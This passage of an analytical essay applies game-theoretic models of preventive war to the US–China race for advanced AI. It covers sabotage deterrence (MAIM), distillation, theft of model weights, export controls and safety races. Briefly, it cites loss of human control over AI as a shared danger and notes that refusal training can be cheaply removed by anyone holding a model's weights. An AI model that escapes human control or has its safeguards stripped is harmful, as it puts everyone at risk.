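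Observability is the least tested of the main ideas. In the experiments by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues, A knows everything about the coming shift, and B cannot hide, delay or abandon it. Historical data are little help, because the best-hidden programmes are the ones researchers are most likely to miss. The theories of mistaken attack and strategic ambiguity therefore rest mostly on a few disputed cases, above all Iraq.

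An experiment could fairly easily test the theory of mistaken attack by having people play Debs and Monteiro's game of secret arming. With the numbers in the earlier example, raising the chance of detection from 0.70 to 0.73 should reduce the chance of an attack from 60 per cent to zero. The results from Nanjing make such a sudden drop seem unlikely, since players there responded only gradually to conditions that should have switched them from war to peace. If governments behave in the same way, a modest improvement in detection would prevent some attacks but would not remove the risk.

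## The race for advanced AI: would a rival attack before it is finished?

In most of the nuclear cases, a stronger state considered attacking a weaker one that was catching up. Since 2025 several researchers have applied the same theory to artificial intelligence, where the state that is behind may have the motive to attack. China, for example, might strike American data centres because it expects the United States to pull too far ahead. Each side fears that the other will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The leader in such a race is B, because it is about to gain power, and the state that would fall further behind is A.

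A weak state has less to lose from a further decline. In the earlier example, where the shift was certain to happen, A began with a 0.8 chance of winning a war and attacked if that chance would fall by more than 0.113. If A begins with a 0.4 chance, the threshold rises to about 0.134. No shift is then large enough to make A attack if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the stronger A. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the costs of a war between them could easily be that high. Much of the debate is therefore about attacks that stop short of war.

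### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the most widely discussed proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. They argue that a state that tries to gain a monopoly of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, either by secretly spoiling the computer runs that train a model or by destroying data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They compare the result to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

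MAIM resembles the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's model, where B does not start a weapons programme because A would see it and attack. That outcome requires (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)G ≤ k, where p<sub>s</sub> is the chance of detection, G is B's gain from success and k is the cost of the attempt. Unlike a secret bomb programme, AI can earn money because companies sell it. If those sales cover the cost of development, k is zero and only certain detection would deter B. An attack would also destroy data centres that B uses for other purposes. That potential loss adds to the deterrent, but only if A is able and willing to attack.

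In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, doubted that a rival would attack before advanced AI was finished. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and no obvious milestone would show when to attack. The threat of attack might even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates these objections in a later essay.

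Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so both could safely wait. MAIM, by contrast, requires each side to be ready to strike early.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to see a rival's progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the final advance took months or years, but an unexpected breakthrough could catch it unprepared.

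The RAND objection about the number of targets applies less to covert sabotage. Though the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's enrichment programme by less than a year, a delay that short could matter more in AI if A is only a year behind B. But A would have to keep repeating the sabotage, and B would learn to guard against it, as Iran did.

### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, wrote about AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI will not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike, or to build a perfect defence against its missiles. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test either under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its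 command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

The bargaining model can represent nuclear deterrence as a high cost of war to B. Suppose A has a 0.4 chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.3 per period. War today is then worth (0.4 − 0.3) × 20 = 2 to A. Suppose also that B's AI will reduce A's chance of winning to zero next period. If A's nuclear weapons still work, fighting will still cost B 0.3, so B may leave A as much as 0.3 per period. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 to A, and A does not attack. If the AI also lets B destroy A's weapons without loss, A will get nothing after this period. Peace is then worth only 1 to A, and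 A attacks.

In this example, A attacks if it expects B's cost of war to fall below about 0.05. For that to happen, AI would have to remove more than four fifths of the harm A can do to B. But the example assumes A gets the full benefit of its deterrent in later bargaining. If B could use its new strength to extract every concession short of nuclear war, A might end up with nothing even though its weapons still worked.

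Fearon's argument concerns what AI can do, but A acts on what it believes AI can do, as Mueller points out in the same collection. Even if B's first strike would fail, A may start a war if its leaders think B will soon be able to disarm it. In the example, A attacks if it is more than about 82 per cent sure that AI will disarm it. If war today would do A only 0.2 of damage, the threshold would be about 47 per cent. A mistaken fear is therefore more likely to cause a war when A thinks attacking would do it little damage.

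Mazarr expects the shift to be gradual. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that a scientific discovery or a new product will take years to become a practical advantage. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

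A slow shift in power can still be dangerous, because several small losses can together justify an attack, as in the earlier example of a long decline. Gradual progress reduces the danger if A can use the time to catch up, perhaps by copying or stealing B's models, so that its decline stops early.

### What raises or lowers the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework instead of a formal model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes four main variables from a later version of their study:

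- **The expected shift in power.** A large, sudden and lasting shift is the most dangerous.
- **How well an attack would work.** A has less reason to attack if B can rebuild quickly.
- **What an attack would cost.** The cost includes retaliation and the risk of a wider war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A has more to fear if it expects B to attack it, or to make extreme demands, once B is stronger.

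A rough inequality shows how these fit together. Let L be A's loss if B uses its new power against A, q the chance that B will do so, e the chance that an attack now would stop the shift, and c the cost of that attack. A attacks if

e × q × L > c.

Suppose that L is 10, c is 2 and q is 0.5. If an attack has a 0.8 chance of working, it saves A an expected 4, which is more than c, so A attacks. If the chance is only 0.3, the attack saves an expected 1.5, which is less than c, so A holds back. The RAND paper therefore recommends spreading AI development over many protected data centres, so that it doesn't depend on a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) goes further and recommends giving such resilience a higher priority than winning the race.

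But protected data centres take time to build, and A may see that its chance of a successful attack is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. A then has a reason to attack before they are finished, just as an attacker may want to bomb a reactor before it starts operating. Dispersal is safest before A has any strong reason to fear B's AI.

Mueller also considers preventing an attack by threatening retaliation or by rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology. Threats work poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

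Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely, and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If this is right, the most dangerous situation would resemble the nuclear cases, with the leader attacking a rival that is catching up.

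The models suggest that this is because a government that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas one that is behind has to rely on predictions. Bas and Coe similarly found that, for weapons in general, wars before anyone has a weapon should be rare unless others have already shown what it does. AGI might also provide better means of sabotage, which would raise e and lower c. But the estimate that war is unlikely is a judgement by two analysts, and nobody has the data to calculate the probability.

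### Speed and uncertainty

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. On this view, a faster and more open race could be safer because governments would come to share the same expectations. Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries rushing to win neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

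In the models, openness usually helps prevent an attack. In Bas and Coe's model of a two-stage programme, good intelligence nearly eliminates mistaken attacks, because A can wait until it knows that B is close. Speed makes A more willing to attack, because it raises λ, the chance that B succeeds in the coming period. In the Soviet bomb example, with war costs of 0.15 per side, A waits if it expects B to need ten years on average (λ = 0.1) and attacks if it expects three (λ = 0.33).

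A very fast advance could still prevent war by giving A no time to react. But B could not count on this unless it kept its progress secret, and secrecy would recreate the uncertainty that Kreps wants to avoid.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM against its critics, wrote that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the leading state could earn that trust. They use signalling games, in which one player gives something up and may reveal its intentions by doing so.

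In these games, B is about to gain a lead large enough that it could threaten A's survival at almost no risk. B knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, but A does not. B chooses a signal, and A then decides whether to attack. If A does not attack, B gets its lead and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose that a preventive war would cost each side 2, that A would lose 10 if B exploited its lead, and that an aggressive B would gain 6 by doing so. A restrained B would gain nothing. If B sends no signal, A attacks when it puts the chance that B is aggressive above 2/10, or 20 per cent. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

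| Signal | When B pays | Can it prevent war? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it exploits its lead | Yes, if the penalty is at least 6 |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent on a gesture | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost, such as upkeep of a base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, but it gets the money back if it shows restraint | Yes, if the deposit is at least 6 |

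Sunk costs can't show A that B is restrained, because an aggressive B has more to gain from avoiding a war. A restrained B would accept a sunk cost of at most 2 to avoid losing 2 in a war. An aggressive B would accept up to 8, because it would avoid the same loss and then gain 6 from its lead. An aggressive B would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained B would, so A learns nothing from seeing B accept one.

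A promise works differently. If the penalty for breaking it is 6 or more, even an aggressive B will keep it, so A does not need to know which kind of B it faces. If the penalty is only 4, an aggressive B will make the promise, avoid the war and then break the promise for a net gain of 2.

A promise can also reveal B's intentions, but only under unusual conditions. An aggressive B must prefer war now to leaving its lead unused, perhaps because it fears that A will catch up. If it counts leaving the lead unused as a loss of 3, and the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 8, an aggressive B will refuse to promise and A will attack it. A then learns B's intentions correctly, but this does not prevent the war.

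Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be large enough to make the United States keep a promise to China. American voters might not punish a president for breaking it, and other countries would have little power to punish a dominant United States. An alternative is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. But AI might make the United States so rich that the loss seemed trivial, or so powerful that it could take the chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of aggression, which would force the United States to attack two targets at once.

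B's intentions may also change before it gets its lead, for example after an election. Patell and Guest calculate that A will attack despite the signal if the chance that a restrained B turns aggressive is above c/L, which is again 20 per cent in the example. This assumes that the new government would gain more than 6 from exploiting its lead, or would care less about the penalty. Otherwise the penalty of 6 would restrain it too.

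B can more easily convince A of its restraint if A is unsure about the technology as well as about B. A may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that B will be the one to get it, and that B would use it for conquest. If A gives each of these an even chance, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent needed for A to attack. If A became certain of the first two, the chance would rise to 50 per cent and A would attack unless B could reassure it. B's promises therefore matter most once its AI has proved powerful, but A will also find them hardest to believe then.

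B could avoid the problem by making exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A would also have to be sure that B had no secret AI system without the restriction. Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, such as diplomacy, written rules for how AI systems should behave, and limits on their use inside government.

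### When both sides can sabotage

In Patell and Guest's games, only A can attack to stop the other side's AI. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China can each sabotage the other. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

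Two countries may sabotage each other even though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A country that sabotages gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival does not, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival does, so both choose sabotage and each gets 1.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option to strike first, and each makes the rivalry worse. The first-strike effect agrees with Fearon's account of preemption. The repetition effect is more surprising, though it resembles the result of Tingley's experiment, in which experienced players fought more when the future mattered more.

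Cooperation becomes possible, though not certain, in Root's games when AI also endangers both countries, such as through misuse by terrorists or loss of human control. In the invented example, suppose that any sabotage makes such a disaster more likely and lowers each side's payoff by 2. If both countries are peaceful, each gets 3 and would get only 2 by sabotaging the other, so neither has a reason to change. But a country that expects sabotage still does better by joining in, which yields −1, than by staying peaceful, which yields −2.

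These results assume that a state gains from sabotaging its rival. Rehman and colleagues doubt this, because they think a state could not do enough damage without risking a major war. If they are right, the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model.

### What governments seem to believe

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the theory, but people in an exercise do not bear the consequences of a war.

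Real governments do not yet seem to see the race this way. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. CNAS found in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority in Beijing but was not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. It also recommended that American policymakers rehearse how and when they might stop a Chinese AGI project, so at least some analysts in Washington take the possibility seriously.

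In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely for now. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. This could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

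By December 2026 nobody had reported a military attack by one state on another's AI project to prevent a shift in power. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but during a war that had already begun. Most attacks on nuclear plants also took place during wars that had started for other reasons. If attacks on AI projects followed a similar pattern, Taiwan would be the most likely setting, because China claims the island and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there becomes a war.

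## Stolen or leaked AI models: which model of diffusion fits

A state that is behind in AI can copy the leader instead of attacking it. The leader is then the declining state, A, and the copier is the rising state, B. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. B can steal the file or download it after a leak. B can also train its own model on answers from A's model, a method called distillation.

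In Bas and Coe's model, λ is B's chance of acquiring the weapon in each period, and it depends partly on skill at espionage. But they and the other theorists of preventive war had muskets and nuclear weapons in mind, so extending their models to stolen AI is an inference. The numbers in the worked examples are only illustrative.

### Distillation and the dispute over its effect

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory (2026), the companies have taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They send requests through intermediaries that hide the user's location, and spread the work over several providers.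 The agencies call this copying, known as distillation, the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too.

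The timing gives the second view some support. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American research organisation, compares the two countries on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the campaigns that the agencies describe took place after January 2025, so they can hardly explain the earlier narrowing, though they may have kept the gap from growing more. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release them until August and September 2025.

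The companies also differ greatly in how much they took. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek's share was too small to make any real difference to its next model.

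Distillation also has technical limits. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation lets a company reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Small copies also lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics test, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

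*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) draws on Beren's experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other firms' models. He says developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. B has to do that training itself, which takes a lot of computing power.

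In the models' terms, distillation raises λ gradually and limits the shift in power, because B follows A without overtaking it. A can also interfere with distillation, and the agencies advise American companies that suspect it to alter their AI models' answers slightly to make the copied data less useful. But in Vićić and colleagues' model of the Stuxnet worm, sabotage discourages B only while B doubts that A is capable of it. Chinese developers can read the advisory, so the altered answers might slow them but should not discourage them.

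### How long a stolen model keeps its value

Stealing the weights gives B the whole model at once, without the cost of training it. But AI models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new generation. A thief who took the best American model today might therefore gain only what its own side would have built some months later.

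In the Soviet example with war costs of 0.05 per side, B's weapon lowers A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.4. If this loss begins next period, its present value to A is 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 if it lasts forever, but only 0.4 × (0.95 + 0.9025) ≈ 0.74 if it lasts two periods. War costs the two sides 0.1 × 20 = 2 together, which is far less than the permanent loss but more than twice the temporary one.

Suppose A is certain that B will steal the model next period. War today is worth 15 to A, and peace without theft would be worth up to 17.15. A permanent loss would reduce the value of peace to 9.55, so A would attack, but a two-period loss would reduce it only to 16.41, so A would not. A would attack if it expected the loss to last at least seven periods. If a period is a year and the theft moves B forward by seven months, the value of peace falls by about 0.2.

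These figures assume that B uses the stolen model only to demand a larger share while its advantage lasts. But a short advantage also gives B a reason to fight, because victory is permanent in the formal model. With the stolen model, B can expect (0.6 − 0.05) × 20 = 11 from war. If A conceded everything for two periods and as much as it credibly could afterward, B would get only about 6.5. B would therefore attack, and A, foreseeing this, would attack first. This agrees with Bas and Coe's simulations of frequent new weapons.

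B would accept a settlement only if war cost each side more than about 0.17 per period. A war between two nuclear powers, such as the United States and China, would probably cost more than that. Between two states without nuclear weapons, a brief advantage from a stolen model could be more dangerous than a lasting advantage that A had time to accept.

A loss of 0.4 is also much larger than a theft seems likely to cause at present. Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it immediately ranked third on one independent index (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On the index that SCSP uses, Kimi K3 scores 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 163. A theft that closed this five-point gap seems unlikely to halve A's chance of winning a war.

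This could change if developers kept their strongest models to themselves, because a thief would then gain more than the public gap suggests. A stolen model might also speed up B's own AI research, making the advantage grow instead of fade. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes AI's effect on AI research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects it to become stronger within a few years. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a state has little reason to attack a rival that is gaining gradually, but much more reason if the rival's gains are sudden and quickly bring a decisive advantage.

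### Theft that nobody notices

Building a bomb usually takes a state years, which gives its rivals many chances to notice. Stealing a model takes much less time and leaves the original in place. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it in about eight hours at 100 megabytes a second. If A limits the traffic leaving its network to 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take about a month, and A would be more likely to catch the thief in time.

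If B can already run the stolen AI model when A discovers the theft, A has missed its chance to prevent the shift, and the formal models predict a settlement instead of a war. An attack would also accomplish little, since B may have copies in many places that A cannot recall. In Debs and Monteiro's formal model, by contrast, an attack destroys whatever B has invested.

The threat of attack is also a poor deterrent against theft. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, where an attempt to arm costs B 0.1, A must detect 72 per cent of attempts to deter B. If stealing an AI model costs B only 0.01, A must detect about 97 per cent. Detection counts only if it comes before B can use the model.

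A can lower λ by protecting its own computers, an alternative to war that it lacked in the nuclear cases. In the Soviet example with war costs of 0.15 per side, waiting is worth about 14.1 to A if the chance of diffusion is 0.10 per year and 15.6 if it is 0.05. A should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.5, more than the whole disputed benefit for a year, for security that halves the chance of theft. Security is worth less if the stolen model will soon be out of date, but A then also has less reason to fight.

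The models predict a settlement after diffusion, but this requires A to know that diffusion has happened. In the low-cost example, B would accept any share above 0.15 before the theft, but afterwards it can expect 0.55 from a war. If A does not know about the theft and offers 0.2, B would rather fight. B could avoid war by showing what it has, but A might then find the thief or cut off B's supply of chips. A secret theft may therefore cause a war through private information, which is Fearon's other explanation for why bargaining fails.

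A may also suspect a theft that never happened. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has stolen its model, and then B's models suddenly improve. If such an improvement is 90 per cent likely after a theft and 30 per cent likely without one, A should raise its estimate to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent. Rapid progress is weak evidence of theft because AI developers often catch up without stealing anything. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, for example, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Pruet and colleagues add that AI may rediscover technical secrets, so secrets could spread without spying.

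### Computing power as a second stage

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it. A few connected machines can run one copy, but B would need large data centres to run enough copies to speed up its weapons research or its economy. Suppose the shift in power is proportional to the number of copies B can run, and is 0.4 if B can run as many as A. If B has a tenth of A's computing power, the shift is 0.04. That is less than the combined war costs of 0.10 in the low-cost example, so A would not attack even if it knew the theft would succeed.

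But B's computing power may grow. Bas and Coe's 2016 model of a two-stage programme can represent this if the first stage is the theft and the second is gathering the chips. In the example for that model, once A knows that B is in the second stage, it attacks if B's chance of finishing in the next period is above 0.123. A would therefore attack on learning of the theft if B had a 0.4 chance of getting enough chips in the next period, but would wait if export controls held that chance to 0.1.

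In the nuclear version, if A waits in the second stage, B eventually succeeds. A stolen AI model loses value while B looks for chips, so delaying B may be enough. Suppose the model stays useful for seven months. If B has a 40 per cent chance each month of gathering the chips, it has a 97 per cent chance of running the model in time. If controls reduce the monthly chance to 5 per cent, B's chance of running the model in time falls to 30 per cent.

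American controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, and AsiaOne reports that Washington announced further restrictions in November 2026. Chinese companies can get around some of these controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad through the cloud. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI says the gap in ability probably won't narrow much within two or three years, and gives reasons why it might widen. The longer term is less certain because China may make more of its own chips. If A expects its controls to fail eventually, it has to worry about B's computing power as well as theft.

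A can see large data centres and strike them even after B has the weights. An attack would leave B's copies of the model intact, so it would only delay B, as a raid delays a nuclear programme. The effect of an attack also depends on how much computing power a dangerous use requires. Pruet and colleagues warn that it might be essentially impossible for outsiders to observe a discovery made in a small data centre.

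The same paper proposes measures that would help estimate these quantities, including the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality and the time a government needs to redirect its computing power to a national purpose. For a state that had just stolen a model, that redirection time would be part of the interval in which A could still respond.

### Public leaks

In all the models of preventive war, A knows who B is. After a public leak, anyone with suitable computers can be B. In March 2023, for example, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta had released the model to approved researchers only. Destroying one user's copy leaves the others intact, just as defeating one tribe in New Zealand did not stop traders from selling muskets to the next.

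Bargaining fails too, because A has little to offer a terrorist group that wants to use a model to make a biological weapon, and may not know where the group is, which makes it hard to threaten. With a rival government, A can offer trade or territory and threaten to retaliate if the agreement is broken. A leak may also barely change the balance between A and a rival state, B, since both can use the model and both are exposed to the same groups. Their situation then resembles the version of Root's game in which AI endangers both countries and cooperation becomes possible. A and B could both gain from helping each other secure their models, much as the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons.

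### Races in which rivals learn about each other

Another group of models leaves out war and describes how much safety states will sacrifice to win a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that differ in research capability. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and more care slows it down. The winner uses the technology, and its level of care is the probability that it avoids a disaster that would harm both states.

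Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public, for example because espionage has made secrecy impossible. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close take more risks. Public knowledge makes the race more dangerous overall only if small differences in performance largely decide who wins. In one set of parameters, it starts to do so when a performance lead of 0.5 gives about a 95 per cent chance of winning.

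In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of care equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the two states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6, the leader's care is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.

Spying in this model reveals B's and A's capabilities but does not change them. A theft would also reduce A's lead, which Emery-Xu and colleagues do not consider. If a theft that both sides knew about cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, the same formula would give a level of care of 0.25 and a 75 per cent risk of disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a weak or moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, and theft could let it catch up.

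Better information can also help rivals slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that risk a shared disaster when AI advances faster than safety research. If the danger is great enough, each may hold back as long as the other does. This restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide new abilities until release, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when companies cannot observe each other well, the race can become a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first.

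Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, spying that only reveals hidden progress could make restraint easier. Theft has a less certain effect. A leader that expects rivals to steal each advance within weeks gains less from racing ahead, but it may also feel that pausing is too risky while they are so close behind.

### Three assumptions about how AI spreads

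The best model depends on how B gets the technology and what it still needs afterwards.

| Assumption | Closest model | When A might attack | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow imitation | The Soviet bomb, with λ rising over time | When B is about to catch up and A expects the loss to last | A also keeps advancing, so B may never catch up |
| Sudden, undetected theft | A supplier's secret transfer, as in the Khan network | Only beforehand, from fear of a theft | A can lower λ by improving its own security |
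| Theft with scarce computing power | Bas and Coe's two-stage programme | When it learns that B has the weights and will soon have the chips | The stolen model loses value while B looks for chips |

Slow imitation best fits the evidence from 2026. Chinese and open-weight models have followed American ones by months, and distillation is one of several causes. The Soviet model then predicts that A will not attack, because each advance B copies is small and A soon has another. The prediction would change if one advance brought a large and lasting gain in power, as the atomic bomb did.

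An undetected theft makes war unlikely for a different reason. A learns of the shift too late to prevent it. B could also benefit faster than the comparison with Khan's sales suggests, since running a stolen model takes much less practical skill than running centrifuges. A's important decisions come before the theft, when it chooses how much to spend on security and how much of its work to keep within a spy's reach.

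If B steals a model but lacks the computing power to use it widely, A still has time to act and a visible target. A therefore has more reason to consider force than under the other two assumptions, provided the model will still be valuable by the time B has that computing power. Good intelligence about B's chips would let A safely wait longer, as it does in the nuclear version. But A would also need to know whether B had the weights, because building data centres for one's own models looks much the same from outside as preparing to run a stolen model.
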